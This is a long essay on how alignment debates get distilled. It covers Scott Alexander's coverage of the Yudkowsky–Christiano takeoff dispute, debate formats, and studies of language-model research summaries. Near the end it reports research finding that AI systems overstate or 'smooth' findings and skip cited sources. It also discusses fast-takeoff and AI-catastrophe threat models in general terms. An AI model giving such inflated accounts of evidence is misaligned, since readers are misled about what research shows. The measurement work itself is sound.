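- AI may well become general early, while it is still weaker than a human, as Christiano expects. But its developers would then give it perhaps a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano needs years to pass before the result is dangerous.

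The last of these appears much later in the transcript, and the two men come closer to agreeing there than anywhere in the section on chimps. Both can accept that a general AI might start out weak, but they disagree about whether it would stay weak long enough for the world economy to double.

Alexander expands on the premise in Astral Codex Ten by noting that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimp and from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. He also converts evolutionary time into research time. Chimps and humans are about 7 million years apart, out of some 500 million years since the Cambrian period. AI research began around 1955, so the same fraction of its history is about one year. Going from chimp-level to human-level AI that quickly would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because a chimp-level AI probably couldn't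 double the world's output. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, but it shows what the analogy would predict.

To explain Christiano's reply, Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products but has never had a Sales department. When the CEO finally starts one, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. This apparent leap in ability is possible only because the company neglected something obvious for years. In the analogy, evolution was similarly neglectful, but AI firms that want to make money won't be.

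The analogy is excellent, partly because a reader needs no biology to follow it. It also favors Christiano's side on the point in dispute. Everybody knows that a company needs to sell things, but Yudkowsky thinks the missing ingredient of intelligence could be hard to find, as powered flight was before the Wright brothers. Alexander offers no equally memorable picture of Yudkowsky's reply. He quotes its opening at length but leaves out the argument from genes, which holds whatever evolution was selecting for. He says that Yudkowsky "sort of kind of" grants Christiano's point and falls back on an older paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which says that people should reason about how AI will work instead of trading analogies. Alexander finds it odd that someone with this view keeps mentioning chimps, and decides that the example shouldn't carry much weight. But in the transcript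 Yudkowsky uses chimps and humans mainly as evidence of what it is possible to build.

McDougall was writing about a later conversation on technology forecasting, so he covered the chimps in a background summary and told readers who knew Alexander's post to skip it. He quoted the Sales department paragraph in full and added that million-dollar bills don't tend to lie on the pavement for long. He left out Yudkowsky's reply about chimps and ended with Christiano's argument.

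| Step | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Astral Codex Ten | McDougall's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution did not select chimps for technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company without a Sales department | No | Yes | Quoted from Alexander |
| Seven million years is like one year of AI research | No | Yes | No |
| Handaxe-making abilities turned out to be general | Yes | Yes, in a long quotation | No |
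| A few genes provided many abilities at once | Yes | No | No |
| A weak general AI would not stay weak for long | Yes | Partly, in the part on self-improvement | No |
| Culture may explain the jump | No | No | Yes, in a footnote |

McDougall's footnote draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Toddlers do about as well as apes on most tests of intelligence but are far better at learning from others, so human abilities may have jumped when humans became able to pass on culture. Neither debater relies on this alternative explanation in the section on chimps.

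He also adds evidence about how common jumps are. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts had looked for jumps in 38 technological trends and found ten large, well-supported ones, each worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ten out of 38 is not a fair estimate of the frequency, because the team had picked trends that might contain jumps. A commenter who tried to work out a fair estimate got 24%, while Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. Alexander had cited Grace for examples of smooth progress and mentioned no such rates.

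Something like Yudkowsky's missing reply also appears in the argument of another participant, Rob Bensinger, who said that to estimate the effect of the first nuclear bomb, one should study the physics of nuclear bombs, not the record of the first telescopes and steam engines. McDougall applies this to intelligence, which has already taken over the world at least once. He could restore this part of what Alexander had dropped only because he had gone back to the conversations.

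### What kind of distiller Alexander is

Alexander fits Wentworth's description of an independent distiller fairly well. He explains why a debate matters, finds new examples, picks out the main story and relates it to what people should do. The main difference is that he wrote for a broader audience than Wentworth had in mind, people who had come to his blog for medicine or politics.

Alexander has closer contact with the people he describes than an independent distiller would, though not as close as an adjunct's. While preparing the post, he talked to Christiano and learned that Christiano, who argues for gradual progress, still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which makes the dispute less stark. Alexander had already told readers that the two knew each other. Scene Wiki, an automatically generated index of the blog, preserves a conflict-of-interest notice in which he called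 Christiano "generally great". He mentions no similar conversation with Yudkowsky. He lists the assumptions he thinks lie behind Yudkowsky's position on self-improvement and labels the list as his own guess, whereas an adjunct distiller would have asked Yudkowsky.

Alexander is also not a technical specialist. In another LessWrong thread, he asked some "very dumb questions" as "someone who doesn't understand ML at all", including whether language models' scores were now so close to the theoretical limit that they had little room to improve. Olah and Carter thought that distillers should understand research as deeply as the people doing it. Alexander didn't need that depth because the takeoff debate consists mostly of verbal argument about history, economics and evolution, much of which a widely read person can judge. His method would be little help with a theory whose difficulty lies in the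 proofs.

It is harder to tell whether researchers used his posts. Some of Alexander's readers certainly knew the field, and they argued in the comments about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. One conceded that a graph of playing strength inside DeepMind's London office, over about four of the 54 years of computer Go, would have looked smooth, but thought this made Christiano's view useless because somebody can always find a smooth line afterward. The commenter put Yudkowsky's complaint better than Yudkowsky sometimes did. However, there seems to be no record of a researcher who changed a project because of what Alexander wrote. The best example of anyone building on his posts is McDougall, a student who went from the blog to the originals and then wrote something himself.

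### Alexander's advice on explainers

In 2026 Alexander was an adviser at Inkhaven, a month-long bootcamp whose participants must publish a post every day or leave. He missed the first half and wrote *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* on Astral Codex Ten to make up for it. One of its fifteen items is "Against explainers", though he admits that some of his own posts are probably explainers.

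Alexander found that many of the participants' explainers felt hollow. The writers wrote them only because they felt they ought to, which didn't help them decide what to include. An AI explainer could contain tips on prompts, complaints about data centres or the number of layers in a network. Someone who thinks AI is a scam can simply write down their reasons. Alexander advises people who must write an explainer to answer a specific question, and to imagine a curious child asking it.

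The takeoff post passes this test easily because it can leave out anything that doesn't bear on whether AI will arrive gradually. A student who picks a paper from a contest's reading list is more likely to write a hollow explanation. But the advice fits less well when readers already want a particular thing explained. An Astral Codex Ten commenter who writes book reviews, encyclopedia entries and expositions of probability theory said they don't have these problems. They know something about who will read the piece and what those readers will find useful, and this determines how it should differ from existing explanations.

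The reader seems to be right about most distillation in alignment. Wache took no side in a quarrel, but her post is still tightly focused because she was writing for people who wanted to understand one theory and had found the original hard to read. Demski's request for help with infra-Bayesianism had a similar audience. Alexander's advice suits a blogger who has to attract readers, and elsewhere in the list he warns that a writer has a few sentences to a few paragraphs before people lose interest.

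Scott Alexander recommends using conflict and mystery to hold readers' attention. A science writer can present a question about quarks as a fight between two physicists, though Alexander jokes that this might make the writer "feel kind of dirty". The conflict can also be between ideas, for example if every experiment shows that quarks are small and every theory requires them to be big.

Some of the items apply more directly to distillers. Alexander thinks good writing comes from contact with the world, and he ranks writers by their distance from it. The best live with the tribe they write about, the next best read an anthropologist's book about it, and others read a blog post about the book. By the end of the chain, he says, the writing comes almost entirely from the intermediaries' prejudices. The chimp argument passed through a similar chain. Alexander worked from the debaters' own words,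 McDougall's summary took its central analogy from Alexander, and Yudkowsky's answer was lost along the way.

Another item is whether the writer offers anything that a reader couldn't come up with alone in thirty seconds. A summary of a debate that only lists the obvious points for each side would fail this test. Most of what Alexander added to the takeoff debate would pass, including the Sales department, the IQ figures and the admission that he was confused. He recommends such admissions. In his experience, readers praise his honesty when he tells them where he doesn't understand something, and nothing bad happens.

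### Whether the model depends on one writer

Alexander once said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he finds about one new blogger a year whom he really likes. One of his mentees brought this up, since the first Inkhaven class alone had 40 aspiring bloggers. Alexander clarified in Astral Codex Ten that he had meant brilliant writers, who can make people read about anything. For example, he reads Matt Levine's finance newsletter despite having no interest in finance. He thinks other writers can still succeed by writing competently on subjects their readers already care about, and that dozens of bloggers do.

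Most distillers only need to write plain, correct explanations that start from what their readers know, because researchers who want to use a theory will read those. Alexander's talent is hardest to replace when the goal is to reach people who never meant to read about AI.

Alexander's readers disagree about what that talent is. One told him that they don't think the writing is that great and come for the ideas and analysis. Another, from academic mathematics, admires the prose because it is unobtrusive, and says that writing that sticks out in a mathematics paper is probably bad. Neither describes a talent for clever phrasing. Much of what Alexander did in the takeoff post was procedural. He gathered scattered remarks under one claim, separated objections that don't depend on each other, explained the stakes before the details, quoted people before interpreting them, and said where he was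 lost. Other people can copy these steps, and McDougall largely did. One of McDougall's readers called the result "much more digestible than the originals".

Alexander's analogies are harder to copy. McDougall had some good examples of his own, but he borrowed Alexander's for Christiano's central argument. Wentworth tried to train this ability with exercises at SERI MATS. A newcomer would also lack the audience Alexander had built over years of writing about other things, and his acquaintance with Christiano.

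Alexander has continued to write about AI, and Scene Wiki lists later posts about another researcher's work on takeoff speeds and about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he writes a general blog alone, so he covers what interests him, at a pace his readers will tolerate. When he described his plan in 2022, readers of infra-Bayesianism had asked for help more clearly than readers of any other theory, and a blogger trying not to scare people off had good reason to avoid it.

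## Whether debates between named people flatten technical disagreement

Alexander suggests that a science writer present a question as a fight between two physicists. Readers may then remember who was fighting, and perhaps who won, without learning what they disagreed about. Two of his posts on the MIRI conversations have titles that set Yudkowsky "contra" someone else, and a newcomer could conclude that alignment researchers differ mainly in whether they support Yudkowsky.

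Nobody seems to have published this criticism of Astral Codex Ten in any detail. The best-developed version concerns a different division, between "AI ethics" researchers, known for working on present harms such as biased decisions, and alignment researchers, known for worrying that people will lose control of powerful AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that sorting people into these two camps makes it easier to stereotype them, hides anyone whose views cut across the divide, and raises the risk of destructive conflict. The camps also lose their "surprising validators", people who belong to one group but agree with the other on some point and so help each to understand the other.

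Bristow and colleagues had trouble avoiding the problem themselves. To explain why the division is false, they first had to describe the two stereotypes, and they told readers short of time to skip to the debunking. Alexander gave no such advice, but he was describing real people who had argued with each other.

### A one-third chance

Alexander opens the takeoff post with an older debate. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution had. Alexander compares the debate's status among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates, and writes that the "gradualist torch" has since passed to Christiano. He then mentions Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, but only in brackets, and doesn't return to it in the post.

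It would have changed the ending. Under the heading "And The Winner Is…", Alexander takes the four-point fall in Metaculus's estimate for a slow takeoff, to 69%, as a sign that Yudkowsky had won some people over. But if Christiano gives a fast takeoff one chance in three, he gives a slow one about 67%. The forecasters had therefore started at about 73%, more confident in gradual progress than Christiano was, and finished within a few points of him. They had moved towards Yudkowsky, but they had also moved towards Christiano. (The comparison is rough, because Christiano's figure came from a conversation and may not refer to exactly the same event as the forecasting question.)

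The reader survey has a different problem, because its nine-point scale ran from "strongly Paul" to "strongly Eliezer". Somebody who shares Christiano's odds could choose 1, because they agree with him completely, or 4, because they think a fast takeoff is fairly likely. The final median answer of 7 therefore doesn't correspond to a particular probability. Forecasters may have ended up on Christiano's side and survey respondents on Yudkowsky's because Metaculus asked about an event, while the survey asked about two men.

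The loss also affects what people do. By Alexander's account, a fast takeoff would require researchers to finish the theory of alignment in advance. A reader who learns only that Christiano expects a slow takeoff might conclude that his supporters can neglect this work, even though a one-third chance of needing it is a strong reason to do it.

### Positions missing from a duel

Consider three yes-or-no questions about AI:

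- Will progress stay steady until AI can do AI research by itself?
- Will AI then jump to superintelligence within months?
- Can researchers solve alignment by improving current methods and testing them on weaker systems?

Three yes-or-no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. A debate between two people who disagree on all three shows two of those sets. With *n* questions, such a debate leaves out 2ⁿ − 2 sets, which is 30 for five questions.

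People do hold some of the missing positions. One commenter on a later discussion of the debate expects steady progress until AI can do research, because hardware and investment grow slowly and different designs follow similar trends. The commenter then expects a jump within months, because AIs would think much faster than people and make better use of existing hardware. The commenter thinks arguing about earlier jumps only confuses the question of a jump at that point, since the reasons are unrelated. This person would agree with Christiano about the years before AI can do research and with Yudkowsky about what happens next.

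Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to create infra-Bayesianism, agrees fully with neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky. In her 2023 review of their disagreements, she leans towards Yudkowsky on all three questions. Yet she expects transformative AI later than either man does, because she thinks current systems lack several abilities that will take breakthroughs to develop. She is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because of her own research. She also differs from both over what to aim for, since she has more faith in teaching an AI what people value than in building one that accepts correction.

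Her model of takeoff doesn't fit either side. Christiano had described progress with an equation in which ability *x* grows at a rate equal to its own square:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives *x* = 1/(T − *t*)

Growth speeds up smoothly and becomes infinite at time T. He also argued that a new technology starts out worse than the old one and then overtakes it, so the best available technology never leaps upwards. Kosoy accepts both ideas and combines them. One curve stands for AI that helps with ordinary research, for example as a programming tool, and another for AI that people have designed specifically to improve itself. With invented numbers, and time in years, the curves might be

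*x* = 1/(20 − *t*) and *x* = 1/(5(12 − *t*))

The second starts at a third of the first's level, and the two meet after ten years, when both equal 0.1. The first is then growing by 0.01 a year and the second by 0.05. Ability does not jump at that point, but its growth rate becomes five times higher, and the explosion is two years away instead of ten. Someone watching a graph of ability would call this gradual, but someone trying to finish a safety project would not, because they would have eight fewer years to do it.

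Alexander did leave room for such positions. He imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of growth is the same. In an exchange he reports, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could tell from the test score which abilities would appear at which level. Alexander takes from this that progress can be gradual on the test and sudden in the abilities people care about. The post therefore presents more than two positions, although its title names only two people.

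### Deference

A reader might also skip the arguments and side with whichever person they admire. The shifts on Metaculus and in the survey show that people changed their minds after the debate, but not why. A fairly simple experiment could give half the readers the post as Alexander wrote it and the other half the same arguments attributed to "A" and "B". If the two groups changed their views by different amounts, the names would have had some effect.

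Some evidence comes from LessWrong, though it concerns people who write about alignment rather than people who read about it. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment privately wrote down where he disagreed, but mentioned this only after Christiano had published a reply. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did.

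The student didn't turn his notes into a proper post mainly because it would have taken too much effort. He also feared that readers would see him as a newcomer who thought too highly of himself, and he expected, correctly, that someone better known would write a better reply. Other people in the thread blamed Yudkowsky's habit of condescending to people who asked questions. One said that anyone who disagreed with Yudkowsky or another famous user had to meet a much higher standard to be heard.

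If that is true, a debate between two famous people can look like the whole disagreement partly because others have kept quiet. Alexander did not cause this, but a blogger who covers only the best-known participants will pass the same impression on to readers.

### Counting the titles

The titles of Alexander's posts roughly show how often he presented alignment through named people. The eight alignment posts below date from January 2022 to January 2023. Their titles come from Scene Wiki's *MIRI* and *Eliezer*, the takeoff post, and a Hugging Face dataset of the blog's posts.

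| Title | Person or idea |
|---|---|
| Practically-A-Book Review: Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents | Person |
| Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work | Idea |
| Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds | Person |
| CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference | Idea |
| Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate? | Idea |
| Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing That … AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs | Idea |
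| How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained? | Idea |
| Janus' Simulators | Person |

*Alex Rider is a fictional character in an experiment on a story-writing AI, so that title counts as an idea.*

Three of the eight titles name a person and five name an idea. The proportion is approximate because the eight are not all of the blog's alignment posts from 2022 and 2023, and only two date from 2023. The count also depends on how one reads the titles. Janus is a writer who argued that language models are not agents with their own goals, servants that follow orders, or oracles that answer questions. Alexander's title credits Janus with the theory but names no opponent, so only two of the eight titles present a dispute.

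The post on biological anchors would be a third example if its title were the one Alexander later used for it. At the top of the takeoff post, he lists the earlier parts of the series and calls that one "Yudkowsky Contra Cotra On Biological Anchors", which replaces a description of a forecasting method with a description of a quarrel. This is the clearest case of Alexander turning an idea into a contest, though he did it in a list of links and didn't change the title of the post itself.

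Alexander also uses "contra" in titles about other subjects, including meditation and polyamory. Play Podcasts' listing for the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* includes a February 2023 post against Chris Kavanagh, which opens with a joke that people who want to make it big on YouTube need a "beef" with another celebrity. Two days later, after Kavanagh sent him a kind and reasonable reply, Alexander published a second post apologising for his tone. So the format can make a writer harsher than he wants to be, even when he adopts it as a joke. The takeoff post avoids this problem by treating both men with respect.

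Titles are a weak measure, because a post can discuss people at length without naming them in its title. Scene Wiki's automatic index lists 27 posts between August 2021 and December 2025 that mention "Eliezer" and 14 that mention MIRI. In later years, Alexander also named AI posts after their topics, such as "AI Sleeper Agents" in Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2024) and "Every Debate On Pausing AI" in Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026).

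### What names are good for

The simplest defence of Alexander is that the MIRI conversations were already debates between named people. If he had rewritten the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano as a list of arguments for and against gradual progress, he would have hidden how each man's arguments support one another.

Kosoy thinks the dispute over takeoff speed lies behind several of the other disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If people's beliefs are linked in this way, a debate between the two men leaves out less than the arithmetic above suggests. Suppose people split evenly on the first of the three questions, and each person has an independent chance *p* of siding with the same man on each of the other two. The share of people who agree entirely with one man or the other is then *p*². If the answers are unrelated, *p* is 50% and the debate represents only a quarter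 of people. If *p* is 90%, it represents 81%. Whether the format misleads therefore depends on *p*, which a survey could measure by asking the questions separately.

Naming people also lets a writer check what they believe. Alexander learned about the one-third chance because he could ask Christiano, whereas "the gradualist position" has no probability of its own. When an argument depends on intuition, it also matters whose intuition it is. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often relied on intuitions he could not explain and did not have a good enough record of predictions for others to take them on trust. Making or answering that complaint requires discussing a particular person.

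Another defence is that Alexander quotes people at length and admits mistakes. He printed long passages from both men in the takeoff post, so readers can compare his paraphrases with their words. In the same month, he introduced a book review by saying that he hadn't understood the book (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). The podcast's July list includes the standing notice on his collections of links that commenters usually find two or three of them wrong or misleading, and that he corrects these as he sees them.

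This helps more with errors that readers can spot than with omissions, because a reader who has seen only the post can't know what is missing. Alexander's version of the chimp argument left out Yudkowsky's point about genes, and quoting the start of his reply at length may have made readers think they had seen all of it.

### Lists, cruxes and camps

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky in June 2022 was instead a numbered list of points of agreement and more than two dozen points of disagreement. Readers could accept one item and reject the next, and they could add opinions that a two-sided debate would have left no room for. The graduate student compared the list with his private notes and found 11 points in common. He picked out four of Christiano's other points as especially useful to him and added three of his own. One of the three contradicted both men, who expected AI to become much more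 capable before alignment failures caused trouble. He thought many companies might have to solve alignment problems just to have a product, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

Lists are harder for newcomers to understand. Kosoy thought Christiano's list of separate claims was a reasonable starting point, but difficult to follow in places because he answered Yudkowsky without first restating what Yudkowsky had said. She also thought the tone and many of the details reflected his reactions to Yudkowsky's personal quirks.

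Another approach is to look for a crux, a point on which changing your mind would also change your conclusion. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of their live chat trying to find where their views diverged, which Alexander called "kind of disappointing" to read. This was difficult because Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, and the two look the same until the end. Three months later they found something to bet on. Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds than Christiano that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, before 2025. Alexander had not worked out how this related to the main dispute, but advised readers to move "a little" towards Yudkowsky if it happened.

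One commenter thought it a waste that nobody had systematically used the community's tools for pinning down disagreements, such as "double crux", in which two people look for a single claim that would change both their minds. A question whose answer should shift people's views only a little is a poor crux. The commenter thought the MIRI conversations could have ended with a short, precise account of the disagreement, which would have been easier to distil than the chats. Much of Alexander's work was an attempt to supply that account afterwards.

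Writers can also name camps after an approach. In her review, Kosoy called people who share Christiano's general outlook "Prosers", after "prosaic alignment", which means making AI safe by building on existing methods. She called her own camp "Poets" and chose Yudkowsky as its typical member. Yudkowsky objected to the name and to the suggestion that he thought anyone could solve the problem on paper. He thought neither theory nor experiments on weak systems would be enough, and that humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before continuing. Kosoy amended the review to call him only "sort-of" a Poet. The name "Poets" had misdescribed the camp's most famous member, which a label like "Yudkowsky's view" is unlikely to do.

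Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed a more provocative division of AI alignment in November 2022, using the names of two branches of Judaism. He placed Yudkowsky and MIRI in the "Orthodox" branch, and himself and many researchers in universities and companies in the "Reform" branch. He compared the two on eight points. On the first, the Orthodox think a few elite engineers will decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, so nothing else matters much. The Reform think AI is one of several dangers that affect each other. For example, a war over Taiwan could decide who gets the best chips.

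One LessWrong reader thought the comparison was new and worthwhile, and that it clarified some long-standing divisions. Most of the objections there came from readers who disliked the religious labels or sympathised with the side Aaronson called Orthodox. One said that alignment is a matter of facts and predictions, that these had so far favoured Yudkowsky, and that Aaronson had no evidence for his optimism. Another called the labels purely harmful because they would encourage tribal warfare. A third thought that any real division was the old dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and that the other points did not follow from it. Both camps, for instance, would like mainstream scientists to take the danger seriously.

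The third reader's complaint is the strongest, because eight points with two answers each allow 256 combinations, and Aaronson's scheme has only two. Aaronson had not organised his comparison as a contest between two people, but some of his readers drifted into one. They argued over whether Yudkowsky had made any successful predictions, and one cited AlphaGo as proof that he had been more right than Hanson. Another replied that the success of modern AI contradicted both men.

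### Alexander as a participant

In April 2025 Alexander became a participant in these debates as well as a reporter of them. He and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. He and his team did the forecasting, and Alexander rewrote their material to make it more engaging. This made Alexander what Wentworth calls an adjunct distiller, with constant access to the people whose thinking he was explaining.

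This solved some of the problems of the takeoff post. Alexander no longer had to guess at the assumptions behind a forecast, and the story has no debate between named people, since its characters are fictional companies and governments. But a story can also hide probabilities. It follows one path at a time, and AI 2027 has only two endings, so readers could easily take the year in the title as a firm prediction, though the authors disagreed about how soon such a system would arrive.

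That September Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He counted himself among the many people in AI safety who feel uncertain and look for incremental solutions, in contrast to MIRI's moral clarity. Readers could take his stated position into account, but he was no longer an outsider explaining Yudkowsky to other outsiders.

Arguments about the book could lose content as easily as the takeoff debate had. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* complained that one critic treated the danger as a single chain of events, so that breaking any link would probably make everything fine. As an invented example, suppose a disaster needs four steps, each with a 70% chance. The chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With three separate routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 56%. Two people could agree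 about every step of the book's story and still disagree about the danger, because one thinks there are more routes. A reader who knows only that one liked the book and the other didn't would miss this.

Alexander openly took a side in a dispute in 2026. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote on X that effective altruists had hurt efforts to prevent an AI disaster by being too strategic about what they said. He was criticizing Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and "Open-Phil-ish people", meaning the circle around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Alexander replied that Bensinger's account was untrue, citing Holden Karnofsky, who had put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and Amodei, who had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He also blamed MIRI for helping to start the race to build AI, and told Bensinger, "I increasingly feel like a chump trying to cooperate while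 you're defecting."

Another writer, who regularly talked to the people at Open Philanthropy who had worked on AI risk, thought both men were confused about who believed what. Bensinger had attributed three attitudes to both Amodei and the Open Philanthropy circle, and the writer examined each one.

| Attitude that Bensinger described | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's AI staff |
|---|---|---|
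| Refuse to speculate about dangers that have not appeared yet | Roughly right | Wrong |
| Demand proof that alignment is impossible, but also proof that governments can cooperate | Somewhat fair | Wrong |
| Play down worries in order to gain influence | Mostly wrong | Wrong |

*The writer's judgements, in paraphrase.*

Alexander's reply had a similar fault. He quoted Karnofsky's and Amodei's probabilities together without asking whether they referred to the same event, which made the two men sound as if they broadly agreed. The writer believed that Amodei put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and that the Open Philanthropy staff put it higher. Amodei's 25% may also cover other disasters, such as people misusing AI. In 2022, Alexander had mentioned Christiano's probability only once, which failed to convey its importance.

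Alexander asked Bensinger to say exactly whom he meant, which would have improved the argument. The other writer wanted the same, and supplied a list of Open Philanthropy's former AI staff that included Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra but not Amodei.

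## Language models as explainers of research

In 2022, a reader of the EA Forum copy of Wentworth's call asked when large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would be able to do distillation. Another reader wondered whether anyone had trained GPT-3 on LessWrong posts and had it distil some. This reader expected mostly entertaining results, but thought that even bad ones would teach people to recognise empty writing. By 2026 anybody could paste a paper into a chatbot and ask for an explanation, and researchers had begun to measure how good the explanations were.

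### What a model supplies on request

A chatbot can summarise a paper, think up an example and answer a reader's follow-up questions, which covers much of Wentworth's job description for distillers. He wanted them to produce decent write-ups often, without perfectionism, and a model can write one in seconds. He also wanted them to invent examples unprompted, but a chatbot's user may have to know to ask for them. It is harder to check whether a chatbot can find the core story in an argument, because a fluent summary of the wrong points looks much like a good one.

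A human distiller needs many readers to repay the extra hours of writing. Someone who asks a model for an explanation spends only minutes, and can come out ahead as its only reader. What matters instead is how often the explanation misleads. Suppose it saves *s* hours, asking for it and checking it takes *c* hours, and a share *p* of explanations mislead the reader, at a cost of *m* hours each. Asking is worthwhile on average if

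*p* < (*s* − *c*)/*m*

Suppose an explanation saves a reader two hours and takes 15 minutes to get (all figures here are invented). If a misleading explanation wastes ten hours, the reader breaks even when 17.5% of explanations are misleading. If the reader builds a project on the mistake and loses 100 hours, the break-even rate falls below 2%. Someone deciding whether to read a paper can therefore tolerate a much higher error rate than someone who plans to extend it.

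### How accurate the summaries are

Models seem to rarely invent things when they are given the paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer. The smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash made a few such errors by misreading specialised methods. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones, and the models tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model would not reliably fill the gaps.

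Language models' summaries often leave out the details that limit a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without giving a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

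| Writer | Plain request | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

*Texts with a broad conclusion, out of 100 medical abstracts and 100 summaries of them, as counted by Peters and Chin-Yee.*

Most models did worse when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to give answers that sound confident and widely applicable because human raters reward such answers during training, though they did not test this. They also had models summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for a journal's digest. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts'.

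This measure is strict. It counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, though many careful writers would accept that change. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They ran their last tests in March 2025, and the companies have since replaced all ten models.

Newer models still overstate research findings. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 often inflated the strength of evidence. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that no randomised trials existed but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". One possible cause is that models judge research too favourably. In *Generics in science communication*, language models rated scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or experts did.

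Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems on the harder job of writing a report from many sources. They call overstatement "smoothing", because a report can flatten mixed evidence into one confident story even when each claim has a source that supports it. Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one program searches every cited document for support, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. A model then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more means materially overstated.

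| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

*Results on ResearcherBench, one of four sets of questions that Singha Roy and colleagues used. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents.*

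The true shares are probably lower. A human annotator who separately scored a sample of claims agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. If that rate held for Sonnet 5, about 37% of its claims would still score 3 or more, plus any that the model had missed. Two human annotators gave different scores to 42% of the claims they both scored, though the scores rarely differed by more than a point.

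Much of the problem is that the systems don't read most of what they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and they relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes helped much less. A reader can do something similar by giving a model the whole paper and asking about its limits.

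The systems also overstated more when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because a system that has to pick a winner drops the qualifications that weaken its choice. An example is asking a chatbot whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about takeoff speed. It would be safer to ask what each man's argument depends on.

### Summaries compared with distillation

People still seem to write better summaries than language models, though not on every measure. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had readers compare human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, without knowing who wrote which. Readers ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The texts included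 science news, ordinary news and European law, so the figures don't describe research papers alone. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on one medical document. It used one output per prompt, so it could easily have missed real differences.

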